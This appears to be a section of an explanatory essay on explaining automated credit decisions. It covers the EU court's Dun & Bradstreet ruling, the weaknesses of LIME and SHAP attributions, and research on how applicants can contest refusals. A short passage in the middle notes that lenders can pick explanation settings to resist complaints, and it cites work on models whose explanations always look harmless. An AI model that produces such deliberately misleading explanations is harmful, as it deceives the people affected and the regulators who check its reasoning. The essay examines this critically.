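The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain personal data equal weight in its score. A court in Vienna said the agency's information even suggested that she was creditworthy, and it asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to disclose.

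On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation must explain its system even if the system is complex. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

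The word "actually" could be a problem for surrogates. Even if a linear fit is easy to read, a court could reasonably doubt that it describes the procedure the lender applied when it leaves half of the model's variation unexplained.

The judges also said that the Vienna court could accept, for example, a statement of how far changes in the customer's data would have changed the result. Such a statement is easy to write for the loan applicant, who scored 60 and needed 70. With everything else unchanged, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $16,000 instead of $20,000, earned $50,000 instead of $40,000, or had ten years of credit history instead of five.

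Neither kind of attribution gives these figures. The contribution of debt is zero. Based on the slope for income, a raise of $8,000 should be enough, but an income of $48,000 gives a score of only 68.3.

### When the two sides want different things

A lender that expects a complaint has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to attack. In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that explanations like those from LIME and SHAP fail in adversarial settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests. A lender can choose the method, the neighbourhood and the reference data, and earlier examples showed that each choice can change the explanation. Günther and colleagues cite later work on building models whose explanations always look harmless.

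Even an honest explanation may not help the applicant. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from asking how to get a better one next time. Someone who asks what to change accepts that the decision was correct. Someone who contests it has to show that it was wrong by the lender's own standards, which can happen in two ways:

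- The applicant would in fact have repaid the loan.
- The applicant's true details imply a probability of repayment above the lender's threshold, but the lender's model or records put it below.

An explanation that conflicts with common sense can help reveal a model's error. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. The applicant could argue that the model must be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the linear fit is good enough, such a conflict can establish an error somewhere near the applicant, though not necessarily in the applicant's own case.

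Suppose the true probability of repayment rises with income, but the fit has a slope of −2 percentage points per thousand dollars. If the altered incomes have a standard deviation of $5,000, the income part of the fit has a variance of (2 × 5)² = 100. A model whose predicted probability never fell as income rose could not reproduce any of this downward trend, so the average squared error would be at least 100. If the error is smaller, the model's predicted probability must fall as income rises somewhere in the neighbourhood, and its probabilities there must be wrong.

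The proof assumes that the features vary independently and that every altered copy is close to the applicant. LIME's default settings for tables violate the second assumption. As the income-bin example showed, LIME can then give income a negative coefficient even when the model's output always rises with income, so an applicant who cited that coefficient as proof of an error would be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think a related method based on Shapley values cannot reliably reveal even a nearby error, because it depends heavily on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant.

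Their main objection applies even if the explanation is perfect. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, and a model can be wrong about a slightly different applicant but right about this one. They reach the same conclusion using examples of two other kinds of explanation, counterfactuals and simple rules called anchors.

A model fully determines its gradient, and the model and the reference data determine its exact SHAP values. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that explanations made after the fact have "no formal relationship" to the reasoning behind an output. However, an accurate description of a model's behaviour does not show that the model was right.

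### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could help an applicant contest a decision. The simplest is a mistake in the applicant's record. If the applicant owes $15,000 but the lender recorded $20,000, the correct score is 72.5 and the lender should approve the loan. The lender can't easily object, because the applicant is relying on the lender's own model. To find such mistakes, applicants need to see their data and run the model on corrected values. An attribution may not lead them to the mistake, since a misrecorded feature can have a low attribution score.

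Another kind is information that the model never received. If a system flags a student for cheating, the student could produce drafts and handwritten notes, and a human examiner would consider them. No explanation of the system could contain this evidence, because the system had no feature for it.

The third kind comes from training other models in the same way on the same data. These models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about one applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if 70% of them would refuse the applicant and 30% would approve, a model drawn at random from the group has at least a 30% chance of deciding wrongly. This particular refusal does not necessarily have a 30% chance of being wrong, because if the applicant's details justify a refusal, only the models that approve are mistaken. Still, a lender with no reason to prefer its own model would find it hard to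 defend the refusal as more than chance.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view of counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. They find these explanations easy to understand but inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose on the model, which resembles Freiesleben and colleagues' proposal to let applicants run the model on corrected values. This would give applicants some control over which questions the lender has to answer, and the limit would make it harder for outsiders to copy the model.

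### Debugging and claims that others can check

These objections matter much less for debugging. An engineer can use an explanation to decide where to look for a fault, even if it doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to particular hospitals, and a model that learned that asthma lowered patients' risk of complications because it didn't account for the intensive care that such patients usually receive. A doctor who saw an attribution in which asthma lowered the risk would have good reason to investigate.

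An engineer can also test such a lead. If the husky classifier seems to rely on snow, the engineer can replace the snow in the image with grass and run the classifier again. A change from "wolf" to "husky" confirms the suspicion, whether or not the engineer trusts LIME.

An applicant also needs to be able to check an explanation. The line "debt: −22.5" in a refusal notice can't be checked, because it leaves out the comparison and the rule for dividing joint effects. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's stability, and von Luxburg, in a planned NeurIPS talk, proposes attaching a concrete interpretation to each explanation. For example, a lender could state that any increase in income of up to $5,000, with nothing else changed, would raise the score by at least 1 point per thousand dollars. This is true for the applicant in the first section, because the full $5,000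 adds 5.6 points and smaller raises add slightly more per thousand. A regulator with access to the model could look for exceptions, and finding one would show that the statement was false.
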